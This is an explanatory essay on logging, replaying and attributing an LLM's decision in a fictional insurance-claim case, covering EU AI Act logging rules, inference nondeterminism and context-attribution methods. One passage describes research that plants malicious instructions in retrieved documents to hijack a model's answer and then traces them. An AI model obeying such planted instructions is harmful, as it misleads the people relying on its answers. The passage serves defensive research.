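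The three researchers also built a small open-source Python library to show that the design is practical. Its component for live requests stores hashes of the request and the response, the response time and, optionally, a short preview. This is enough to confirm that the model received a given prompt, but not to run the prompt again. The design leaves full texts to more detailed internal logs with stricter access, which matter most for explaining an individual decision. The library is a proof of concept, and the paper leaves to future studies how auditors would use such a trail and whether it changes anyone's behaviour.

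### Personal data and retention

A complete record of the refusal contains the claimant's letter, a note about her past and perhaps medical details. Ojewale and colleagues advise operators to minimize personal content and to prefer metadata to raw text. This is sensible for a trail that many people can read, but it conflicts with the need to explain decisions, because rerunning the model requires the original text.

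*Mandato* stores hashes in place of sensitive values, so that the operator can disclose the values later without keeping them all in the log. But a hash can only confirm a text that someone has kept. If the insurer deletes everything except the hashes, the claimant can still show that her copy of her own letter matches, but she can't do the same for N, the internal note that harmed her most, because she has no copy of it.

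A better arrangement is to encrypt the full token sequence, keep it in a restricted store with a deletion date, and put only its hash in the chain. The insurer can then delete the text on that date without breaking the chain. For short values such as dates, the software should add a random number before hashing, or anyone could recover a date by trying every day of the year. The handler also needs some protection, because an entry such as "confirmed without opening the letter" is data about an employee as well as useful evidence about a decision. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs should not become an excuse for surveillance of workers.

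The deletion date should depend on how long the claimant can contest the refusal. Deleting the record sooner destroys evidence she may need, while keeping it much longer exposes her data with little benefit to her. Keeping only the records of refusals would reduce the amount of data stored, but the insurer could then no longer explain why a neighbour's claim succeeded.

### What the EU AI Act requires

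The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires logging only for high-risk systems, such as those that filter job applications or score people's credit. The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires that these systems can automatically record events over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it is on the market, and monitoring its operation. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, which must include the times of each use and the input that led to a match. For other high-risk systems, it doesn't mention prompts, retrieved documents or probabilities, so a log might well comply and still be useless for explaining one decision.

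Two further articles set how long logs must be kept. Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to providers, the organisations that develop a system or put it into service under their own name. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, applies to deployers, which use a system under their own authority. Providers and deployers must keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law requires. The duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so an insurer would be unlikely to breach Article 26 by failing to keep reasoning that its model supplier never disclosed.

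The fictional insurer may have no duty under these articles. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) confirm that the insurance category covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not home or motor insurance. The law firm William Fry reads the draft as also excluding systems used solely for claims management. That exclusion seems less certain to me for health insurance than the firm's wording suggests, because the draft's definition of risk assessment includes decisions on whether to "deliver" services under a policy.

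The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed all three articles. They apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to stand-alone high-risk systems (those listed by use in the Act's Annex III), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest as still in development. Outside the EU process, *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) cites a proposed logging format for AI agents. In November 2026, that format was still an Internet-Draft, which is a working document and not a standard.

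The Act applies to systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private health insurer that starts using a high-risk pricing system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore run it for years without any logging duty under the Act.

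## Running a recorded decision again

Suppose the insurer kept a full record of the October refusal. To replay the decision in January, it loads the same model file, feeds in the same 1,184 tokens and has the software pick the more likely word again. No step is random, so the replay should return the recorded output exactly. It nearly always does when the answer is a single word that was much more likely than the alternative, but long answers often come out differently. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that results are not fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0, the conventional setting for always taking the most likely token.

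### Why the same input can give a different answer

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that is even coarser, and a single step inside a model can add up thousands of products.

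GPUs, the chips that run most language models, divide their work among many cores. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued against the common explanation that outputs vary because these cores finish in an unpredictable order. The same matrix multiplication gives identical bits however often a GPU repeats it, and none of the usual operations for computing a language model's output depends on which core finishes first.

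The main cause is variation in how many other people are using the server. To save time, a server processes many requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch changes with the load. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, adapt to that size. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small one, this would leave some cores idle, so a kernel may split a long sum into parts, give them to different cores and then add up the partial results. That changes the order of addition, so the number of other customers can change the rounding of the claimant's result, even though none of their text enters her context.

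Most of these differences are too small to change a word unless two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs of one question that split at such a point. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while the other gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) traces another split to a logit that changed from 24.625 to 24.5. These are neighbouring numbers in BF16, so the smallest possible change reversed the ranking.

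The recorded probabilities therefore give some idea of how easily rounding could change a decision. If rounding lowered the logit for "refuse" by 0.125 and raised the one for "approve" by the same amount, the insurer's 0.80 probability of refusal would become 0.76 and the refusal would stand. A refusal at 0.55 would drop to 0.49 and become an approval. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured this noise in four models and found it significant for token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, but much smaller near 0 or 1. They suggest that the probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate the noise's effect.

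In a longer answer, one flipped token changes the context for everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most had almost no text in common. If the insurer's model writes a paragraph of reasoning before its final word, every token in that paragraph adds another chance of a near-tie.

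Besides load, serving software, model architecture and hardware can cause variation. *Vosti* (2026) lists several speed optimizations in serving software, such as processing a long prompt in pieces or reusing stored results for an opening it has already processed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks, the other requests in the batch can affect which blocks a token uses. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always taking the most likely token. Across the 12, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero with 32-bit arithmetic.

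### A thousand runs of one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". The lab then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which give a request the same result regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

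Both versions of the birthplace are correct, so this experiment is little help in estimating how often a decision would change. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) give a better idea in *Detent*, where they ran 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The wording of Qwen3-30B-A3B's solution changed on 790 problems, but its final answer changed on only 33, or 2.5 percent. For Llama-3.1-70B, the wording changed on 484 and the final answer on 16. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so someone who looked only at the average would have missed these changes, though a different answer could matter a great deal to a person whose case depended on it.

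A model's verdict can change when the same judgement is repeated, even at temperature 0. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used hosted models to judge other models' answers, repeating each judgement. At temperature 0, the flip rate was 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 13 to 14 percent for both at temperature 1. On one question, GPT-4.1-mini's rate reached 50 percent. The paper names rounding and batching as the likely cause of the flips at temperature 0, but outsiders can't inspect the servers to confirm this.

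### Making replays exact

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in one fixed order for every request, which rules out some of the fastest methods. Thinking Machines Lab tested the speed of the smaller Qwen-3-8B by generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. This took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement to the attention kernel. Every request on the server slows down, even if only one needs to be repeatable. Gond and colleagues saw a server's output fall from 931 to 415 tokens per second because one request in eleven required determinism.

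The LLM-42 system generates tokens at full speed and checks them afterwards. At regular intervals, the same model recomputes the latest tokens in a fixed-size block, so that the additions always happen in the same order. The software accepts tokens up to the first mismatch, substitutes the checked token there, discards the rest and continues. Only requests marked as deterministic are checked. More than half of those requests needed no correction.

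BlockLock, a system by Qi and colleagues, uses ordinary kernels and keeps the shape of the batch constant. It pads each prompt to a fixed width and keeps the protected request in the same row, so the kernels split its sums the same way whatever the other requests contain. Detent fixes the choice of kernel in advance, based on the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that outputs vary because the software switches between kernels as the load changes.

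| Method | Cost in its developers' tests | Main limitation | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | 42 seconds instead of 26 | Slows every request | Thinking Machines Lab |
| LLM-42 | 911 tokens per second instead of 931, with one request in eleven protected | Cost grows with the share of protected requests | Gond and colleagues |
| BlockLock | 5.4 to 6.9 percent more time than standard serving software | Needs a fixed batch size; no tests on mixture-of-experts models | Qi and colleagues |
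| Detent | 4 to 17 percent more time per token | Needs tuning to the expected traffic | Xin and colleagues |

These overheads come from different models and machines, so they can't be used to rank the systems. But Xin and colleagues compared their system, Detent, with an adapted copy of LLM-42 on live requests to Llama-3.1-8B. LLM-42's typical response time was 16 to 20 percent longer than Detent's with 2 percent of requests protected, and about four to five times as long with all of them protected. An insurer that wants to be able to replay every refusal must protect every request, which is the worst case for LLM-42.

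All four methods have to be running when the model makes the original decision. If the insurer switches one on in January, its replays will match each other, which is useful for seeing what happens when the input changes. But the October run used ordinary kernels and a batch that nobody recorded. If that decision was a near-tie, the January replays may all give the opposite answer. Exact matches also depend on keeping the same hardware and software.

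### The argument for keeping the variation

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that it is a mistake to make identical outputs the default goal, because fixing one answer per prompt hides the rest of the model's probability distribution. For example, a rare but dangerous answer may never appear in a deterministic test. They would rather have the frequencies of different answers stay stable, and the meaning of answers stay the same even if the wording varies.

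*The Instability of Safety* (2025) supports the concern about relying on single runs. It reports tests of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 876 harmful requests, each run under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. For 32 percent of the requests, the model's decision on whether to comply changed at least once. Running each request only once would not have revealed these changes.

Although this is a good reason not to rely on one run, it hardly justifies giving up exact replay. Random sampling shows how uncertain the model is, whereas rounding noise mostly reflects how busy the server was. An operator can also repeat a random draw by reusing its recorded seed, or make a new draw with a new seed. Xin and colleagues replayed 512 answers sampled at temperature 1 on each of three models, with different requests in the batch, and every answer matched bit for bit. But an exact replay of the decision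 to refuse the claim would look the same whether the model had given refusal a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, so the insurer should also report the probability.

### Working without an exact replay

Repeated runs can substitute for probabilities that a provider hides. They are also necessary when the model reasons before answering, because the probability of the final word then depends on the reasoning in that particular run.

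Suppose 30 complete runs at temperature 1 give 24 refusals. The observed rate is 80 percent, but 30 runs can't establish it precisely. The Wilson interval, a standard method from 1927, gives a range for the true rate from the observed rate $\hat p$ and the number of runs $n$:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a 95 percent interval, $z$ is 1.96. With $\hat p=0.80$ and $n=30$, the formula gives 0.766 plus or minus 0.139, or about 63 to 90 percent. Such intervals contain the true rate about 95 percent of the time. Since this one lies entirely above 50 percent, the insurer can fairly say that refusal was the more likely answer. With 16 refusals, the interval would be 36 to 70 percent, and the insurer couldn't say which answer was more likely.

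The simpler standard error fails when all the runs agree. For 30 refusals in 30 runs it is zero, which wrongly implies certainty, while the Wilson interval is 89 to 100 percent. The wider interval is justified because 30 runs can easily miss a rare outcome. In the Feynman experiment, 8 of 1,000 answers took the rarer branch at the 103rd token, so 30 runs would have had a 79 percent chance of missing it. The Wilson interval also assumes that the runs are independent. Requests sent in the same second may share a batch, so it is better to spread them over a day or more.

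The insurer should also state the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the rate estimates the model's probability of refusal. At 0, it measures how often rounding changes the decision, and with a lead this large, all 30 runs would probably end in refusal.

Feeding a long recorded text back through a trusted copy of the model is a better test than generating a new text. Karvonen and colleagues do this and check, at each position, which token the copy would have chosen with the same seed. An early difference can't spread, because each position starts from the recorded text. More than 98 percent of tokens matched in their tests. When a token doesn't match, they measure how far it scored below the copy's choice. A tiny gap is probably due to rounding, while large or frequent gaps suggest a different model or different settings. The method could reliably detect a model compressed to 4-bit numbers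 from 300 tokens of output, but a single word like "refuse" provides too little evidence.

### After the model's withdrawal

An insurer that runs its own model can keep the file indefinitely, but one that uses a hosted model depends on the provider to keep that version available. OpenAI will shut down the GPT-5 version gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice. If the insurer had used this version for the October refusal, that version would no longer be on the standard service when the claimant complained in January. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. For preview models, the notice can be as short as two weeks.

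Outputs can also change while a model is still available. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide describes the system_fingerprint field, which helps developers track changes to the company's configuration. An operator that logs this value will at least know when a replay ran on a different configuration.

A withdrawn model may still exist. Anthropic committed in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Keeping the weights makes it possible to rerun a decision later, but it doesn't entitle a claimant or an insurer to a rerun.

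If someone reruns the preserved model and gets "refuse" at about 0.80, this is good evidence that the record is accurate and that the model clearly favoured refusal on that input. Getting the same word without a probability is much weaker evidence, since many models would refuse a late claim. A result of 0.62 would mean that refusal's lead had shrunk from 1.39 to 0.49 in logits. Rounding is unlikely to explain so large a change, so the insurer should look for a difference in the model, the template or the input.

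The insurer can't replay the decision without a copy of the old model. It could send the recorded input to gpt-6.1-sol, the replacement that OpenAI recommends, but the result would show only how the replacement behaves. A refusal from the new model wouldn't explain the original refusal, and an approval wouldn't show that the old model had malfunctioned. The new model might help the insurer decide the claim afresh, but to explain the October decision, the insurer would have only the record and any tests it had already run.

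## Scoring the context by removing parts of it

While the old model is still available, the most direct test is to remove part of the recorded input, run the model again and measure how much the probability of "refuse" changes. The eight runs in the insurance case did this for every combination of the policy clause P, the FAQ text F and the note N. Three reasonable methods of turning those eight probabilities into one attribution score per text give different results, even though the arithmetic is correct in each. One ranks N first, another ranks it last and the third gives all three texts the same score.

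### Choices that fix what a score means

A score measures an effect on some target, and in the insurance case the natural target is the probability of the single token "refuse". For longer answers, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability of the model's original response, word for word, or of one statement in it. When scoring a single statement, the method leaves the model's earlier text in place, which can hide the influence of the context. In the paper's example, a response gives a man's year of birth as 1990 and then his age as 34. The year comes from a document, but the age follows from the previous sentence, so the document may get almost no credit for the age. Similarly, if an insurer's model writes "notice came five days late" before "refuse", clause P may get almost no credit for the refusal.

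Whoever scores the context must also choose the size of the units to remove. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences, and suspect that their method works less well on single words because words depend on each other more strongly. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores single tokens, because a user may want to know where one number or name came from. Using larger units can change the result. Removing P or F alone leaves "refuse" at 0.80, but if the insurer treats them as one unit, "the 30-day rule", removing it lowers that value by 0.50.

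Finally, a method has to either delete the text or replace it with something else. Most methods delete it, which can change the meaning of what remains. If one sentence places John in Boston, the next places Charlie in New York and another begins with "He", deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John. Replacing the text can also affect the answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a question-answering model that was right 83.7 percent of the time with no context, about six points better than with the passages a search had found. With three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. The comparison isn't exact, because the usual instruction was to answer only from the context, so the runs with no context needed a different one. Still, an insurer could easily get one score for P by deleting it and another by replacing it with a clause about windscreens.

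Shilpika and colleagues keep the token's position and average over every token that could appear there, instead of picking one replacement. They weight each token by how likely it is given the rest of the prompt. This is an attractive definition of "absent" for one token, but nobody could list all the texts that could replace a whole clause. The scores below use plain deletion, with the probability of "refuse" as the target.

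### Leave-one-out

The simplest method removes one unit at a time from the full context. A text's leave-one-out score is the comprehensiveness of an explanation that names only that text. In the same notation as before, with $A$ for all the texts and $p$ for the probability of "refuse",

$$\text{LOO}_i=p(A)-p(A\setminus\{i\})$$

P scores 0.80 − 0.80 = 0, F also scores 0, and N scores 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. For $n$ units this takes $n+1$ runs. (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, subtract logarithms of probabilities instead, which suits long responses better because their probabilities are tiny.)

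The zeros are correct, but they measure something narrow. A reader who sees a zero beside the policy clause will probably conclude that the model ignored the clause, and the runs don't support that conclusion.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the same failure with an attack. A user asks when the second season of *Andor* comes out, and the context contains both a genuine announcement and a planted instruction to output the same date. Removing either one leaves the other, so both get low scores. To measure the effect, the researchers planted a malicious instruction five times in long documents and used each method to pick the five passages most responsible for the resulting wrong answer. On one set of documents, averaging about 11,000 words, only 17 percent of the passages picked using leave-one-out contained the instruction.

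Running the model on each text by itself found the same planted passages with 94 percent precision, since each copy was enough to cause the wrong answer. In the insurance case, this opposite test raises "refuse" from 0.20 to 0.55 for P and for F, a gain of 0.35, but only to 0.30 for N, a gain of 0.10. This reverses the earlier ranking and puts N last. The method has the opposite weakness to leave-one-out, because it misses texts that work only in combination. For example, "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" together show that Alice is taller than Charlie, but neither sentence does so alone. When Wang and colleagues split an attack on GPT-4o-mini across two texts that worked only together, scoring texts one by one found only 14 percent of them.

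### Shapley values

A compromise is to test each text in every possible company. Start with an empty file, add the texts one at a time, and credit each with the change it makes on arrival. Then repeat this for every order and average. The result is the Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper in game theory on dividing a joint gain among players. For the insurance case there are six orders:

| Order of adding | P adds | F adds | N adds |
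|---|---|---|---|
| P, F, N | 0.35 | 0 | 0.25 |
| P, N, F | 0.35 | 0 | 0.25 |
| F, P, N | 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| F, N, P | 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| N, P, F | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| N, F, P | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The formula gives the same averages without listing the orders. For $n$ texts,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{R\subseteq A\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[p(R\cup\{i\})-p(R)\big]$$

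The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the texts in $R$ come before text $i$. For P, $R$ can be empty, F alone, N alone, or both F and N, and the respective weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. So $\phi_P=0.35/3+0/6+0.50/6+0/3=0.20$.

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full file and the empty one, here 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Leave-one-out accounts for only 0.25 of it. P and F no longer look irrelevant, because each gets credit for the orders in which it is added before its copy.

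The equal scores are also misleading because the three texts are not interchangeable. Removing P and F causes a drop of 0.50, while removing N with either of the others causes a drop of 0.25. From the scores alone, a reader would expect a drop of about 0.40 for any pair. The choice of units also affects the result. If P and F count as one text, the rule gets 0.425 and the note 0.175, although the note itself has not changed.

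### A ranking is not a decision

Neither set of scores shows what would have saved the claim, which is probably what the claimant wants to know. "Refuse" has to fall by more than 0.30 to go below 0.50. In the eight runs, no single removal achieved this, but removing P and F together lowered it to 0.30. Leave-one-out therefore gives zero to the two texts whose joint removal would have saved the claim. It gives its only positive score to a note whose removal would not have saved it, even if one copy of the rule were removed too.

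The same score can also be enough to change the decision in one file but not in another. A drop of 0.25 in the probability of refusal would reverse a refusal at 0.70 but not one at 0.80. An insurer that reports scores should therefore also report the starting probability and the threshold, and test removing groups of parts before stating what affected the outcome.

The target can also be the decision itself, with 1 for "refuse" and 0 for "approve". Wang and colleagues use a yes-or-no target like this in their mathematical analysis. The Shapley values are then 0.5 for P, 0.5 for F and 0 for N, which fairly describes which parts decided the case. But these values hide that the note raised the probability by 0.25, which would have been enough to change the decision with the hospital letter in the file.

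### Fitting a model to random deletions

Exact Shapley values need a run for every combination of units, which is impractical for a long file. The procedure in *ContextCite* settles for a sample:

1. Choose a random subset of the sentences, keeping each with probability one half.
2. Run the model on what is left and record the probability of the original response.
3. Convert that probability to a logit, so that a straight-line fit can't predict a value below 0 or above 1.
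4. Repeat, typically 32 to 256 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sentences were present, and use its weights as the attribution scores.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights. If $v_{ij}$ is 1 when sentence $j$ was present in run $i$ and 0 when it was not, and $y_i$ is the logit from that run, LASSO looks for the constant $b$ and weights $w_j$ that minimise

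$$\sum_i\Big(y_i-b-\sum_j w_jv_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$$

A larger $\lambda$ sets more of the weights to exactly zero. This is reasonable if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by counting a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two. They typically found only a handful of relevant sentences, even in long contexts.

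Sparsity also keeps the number of runs low, because that number grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences but only with the logarithm of the total number. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a 98-sentence article, while leave-one-out would take 99. The same runs can be reused for every statement in the response. Across three datasets and two small models, the method with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and gradients at finding sentences whose removal made the response less likely.

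In the insurance case, we can fit the model to all eight combinations instead of a random sample, and we need no penalty. The fitted weights, in logits, are 0.96 for P, 0.96 for F and 1.02 for N. These resemble the Shapley result, but the fitted model also makes predictions that we can compare with the runs. For a file with only P or only F, it predicts a probability of 0.45 for "refuse", while the true figure is 0.55. Anyone relying on the fit would wrongly tell the claimant that removing the note and one copy of the rule would have won her case.

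A linear model can't represent a case where either of two texts is enough to produce the decision. Cohen-Wang and colleagues anticipated this, and recommend leaving a few combinations of removed parts out of the fit and checking how well the model predicts their effects. This check takes little work, and anyone who uses these scores in a dispute should do it.

### Cutting the cost for long files

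A real claims file might have hundreds of sentences, and the model that processes them might be large. AttriBoT, which Liu and colleagues built, uses three techniques to approximate leave-one-out with less computation.

One way to reduce the computation is to store and reuse the model's keys and values. Each position draws only on the text up to that point, so deleting sentence 40 leaves the keys and values of the first 39 sentences unchanged. Reusing them saves about half the arithmetic in theory and made the computation 1.6 times faster in practice. Another way is to score whole paragraphs first and then only the sentences in the best ones. With ten paragraphs of ten sentences, keeping two paragraphs takes 32 runs instead of 101, and 21 of those are on a much shorter text. The effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing its sentences.

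The largest speedup comes from scoring the context with a smaller model of the same family. Liu and colleagues took responses from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and used smaller Llama models to score the context sentences. Scores from a model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's scores, and those from a model with 1 billion had a correlation of 0.88. Combined, the speedups can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster.

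I would be wary of that last step when explaining an individual decision, because the scores then describe a model that did not make the decision. Liu and colleagues also tested a safer version, in which the small model only discards unpromising sentences and the original model scores the rest. The faster search still has leave-one-out's problem with repeated information. If P and F are in different paragraphs, removing either paragraph changes little, so the search may discard both copies of the rule before it tests individual sentences.

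TracLLM speeds up the calculation of Shapley values, as AttriBoT does for leave-one-out scores. To find the $K$ most influential texts, it divides the context into somewhat more than $K$ groups, scores each group as if it were one text, keeps the $K$ highest-scoring groups, splits those in half and repeats until each group holds one text. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ordinary Shapley sampling with 20 random orders found the planted instructions about as well as TracLLM did, with precision of 0.95 against 0.94, but took 1,876 seconds per answer instead of 404.

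The system also averages only the largest fifth of each text's contributions, because Wang and colleagues noticed that a text often shows its influence only in a few orders and the remaining orders dilute its score. With six orders, that is roughly the largest contribution, which is 0.50 for P, 0.50 for F and 0.25 for N. This ranking fits the insurance decision better than those from leave-one-out and ordinary Shapley values, because it puts the two copies of the rule ahead of the note. However, the scores now sum to 1.25, so they are not shares of the 0.60.

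The number of runs for a context of 100 sentences gives an idea of the differences:

| Method | Runs for $n$ units | Runs for 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $n+1$ | 101 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ | about $10^{30}$ |
| Shapley values from 20 random orders | about $20n$ | about 2,000 |
| ContextCite | chosen in advance | 32 to 256 |
| AttriBoT, keeping two of ten paragraphs | depends on the paragraphs | 32, many on a shorter text |
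| TracLLM with 20 orders, seeking five sentences | grows with $\log n$ | up to about 960 |

The TracLLM figure covers only its Shapley scoring. By default, TracLLM also scores each group by leave-one-out and on its own, then takes the highest of the three scores.

These counts assume that each run returns a probability. If a provider hides it, the insurer has to estimate every entry by repeated sampling. With 100 requests per combination, the eight runs become 800, and N's score of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.06. That is precise enough to show that the note mattered, but a true effect of 0.05 would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise. Methods based on attention weights or gradients need no reruns, but they require access to the model's internals.

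### Duplicated evidence in real documents

Many long documents state the same fact in more than one place, as with the two copies of the 30-day rule. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how common such copies are in long documents with text, tables and charts. They took questions from a standard test in which human annotators had marked the passage containing the answer, then used an AI model to search the rest of each document for other statements of the same fact. About 20 percent of the questions in their main sample had at least one exact copy elsewhere. In financial reports the share was 54 percent, though from only 26 questions. The true rates are probably higher, because two people who independently checked a subset found that the model had missed some copies.

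The researchers then masked the evidence in inputs that contained copies of it. GPT-6.1 Sol kept 94 percent of its originally correct answers when they masked only the marked passage, but 53 percent when they masked every known copy. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the figures were 76 and 20 percent. Across four models, between 41 and 56 percent of the originally correct answers stayed correct when only the marked passage was masked but became wrong when every known copy was. Each model had only 25 to 32 originally correct answers, so the percentages are rough, but the effect is large in all four.

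Yuan and colleagues distinguish three claims: that a passage was necessary, that the answer depended on a fact, and that the model read a particular copy of that fact. Masking one passage tests the first claim and masking every copy tests the second, but neither tests the third. In the insurance case, the eight runs show that the refusal depended on having the 30-day rule in the context. Neither they nor any further deletions can show whether the model took the rule from the policy or from the FAQ list. This could matter legally if only the policy binds the claimant.

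The practical remedy is to find the copies first and remove them as a group. Yuan and colleagues automated this and closed 78 percent of the gap between the effect of masking one passage and the effect of masking every annotated copy. An insurer with standard documents could do better by keeping a list of which texts state each rule.

### When the model already knows what the passage says

If the model also learned a fact in training, deleting the passage that states it may have no effect, even though the passage supports the answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* by controlling what the model knew.

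The final WMDP-Cyber++ dataset has 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Each question comes with six relevant passages, three from a collection later used for training and three from a collection held back. Copies of three models, LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, were then trained on the first collection. With no passages in the context, training raised the accuracy of LLaMA3-8B from 42.2 to 76.6 percent and that of Qwen3-8B from 53.8 to 96.8 percent, so the models had learned the material.

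The researchers applied ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM before and after training. Their target was whether the model answered correctly, and they used four measures. The base-model context attribution score (BCS) concerns the model before training, and asks whether the $k$ highest-scoring passages were both sufficient and necessary. With $a$ for accuracy under each condition,

$$\text{BCS}=\sqrt{\frac{a_{\text{top }k\text{ only}}-a_{\text{none}}}{a_{\text{all}}-a_{\text{none}}}\times\frac{a_{\text{all}}-a_{\text{without top }k}}{a_{\text{all}}-a_{\text{none}}}}$$

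Cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC) compares the ranking of passages before and after training, giving the most weight to the top places. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical. The attribution preservation score (APS) is the harmonic mean of these two, so it is high only when both are high. Source separation precision (SSP) is the share of passages that a method correctly classifies as ones the model had or had not trained on. Guessing would give 0.5.

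| Method | CAC | BCS for the top three passages |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 / 0.39 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.49 / 0.38 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 / 0.42 / 0.46 | 0.13 / 0.53 / 0.45 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 / 0.34 / 0.47 | 0.43 / 0.42 / 0.43 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 / 0.34 / 0.37 | 0.53 / 0.65 / 0.66 |

(The three figures in each cell are for LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B.)

The rankings changed considerably after the model was trained on the material. TracLLM was usually best at picking useful passages before training, but its rankings were among the least stable. No method had an APS above 0.48. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which depend on the probability of the response, shifted downwards after training. TokenShapley's scores hardly changed, because it compares hidden states instead of measuring the effect of a deletion. The best result for source separation was 0.52, barely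 better than chance.

Trinh and colleagues distinguish whether the text of a passage contributed to an answer from whether the knowledge in it did, and they conclude that the scores are unfaithful when the context overlaps with what the model knows. I think this conclusion is too strong for at least one reading of the scores. If the model answers correctly with or without a passage, a score near zero correctly indicates that the text made little difference. But it would be wrong to read that score as "this passage does not support the answer" and discard evidence that a claimant or a judge would need.

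The test of source separation is also difficult by design, because it includes only questions that the trained model could answer without context and the untrained one could not. On those questions, deleting a held-back passage might well change as little as deleting a familiar one. The methods were also never designed to sort passages by source, so the researchers had to add rules for converting scores into labels. Those rules do not fully explain the poor results, since varying the cut-off on the two smaller models did not help either. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that brief extra training is only a stand-in for knowledge acquired in the original training, which may behave differently.

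In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed a fact in the retrieved passages to a false one and checked whether the model's answer changed with it. This required no training. Across six models, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the answers they could classify kept the original fact, and so came from memory. They then tested how well leave-one-out scores could distinguish these answers from the ones that followed the passages. The result was 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing the model's probabilities at the disputed token with and without the whole context did better, averaging 0.79.

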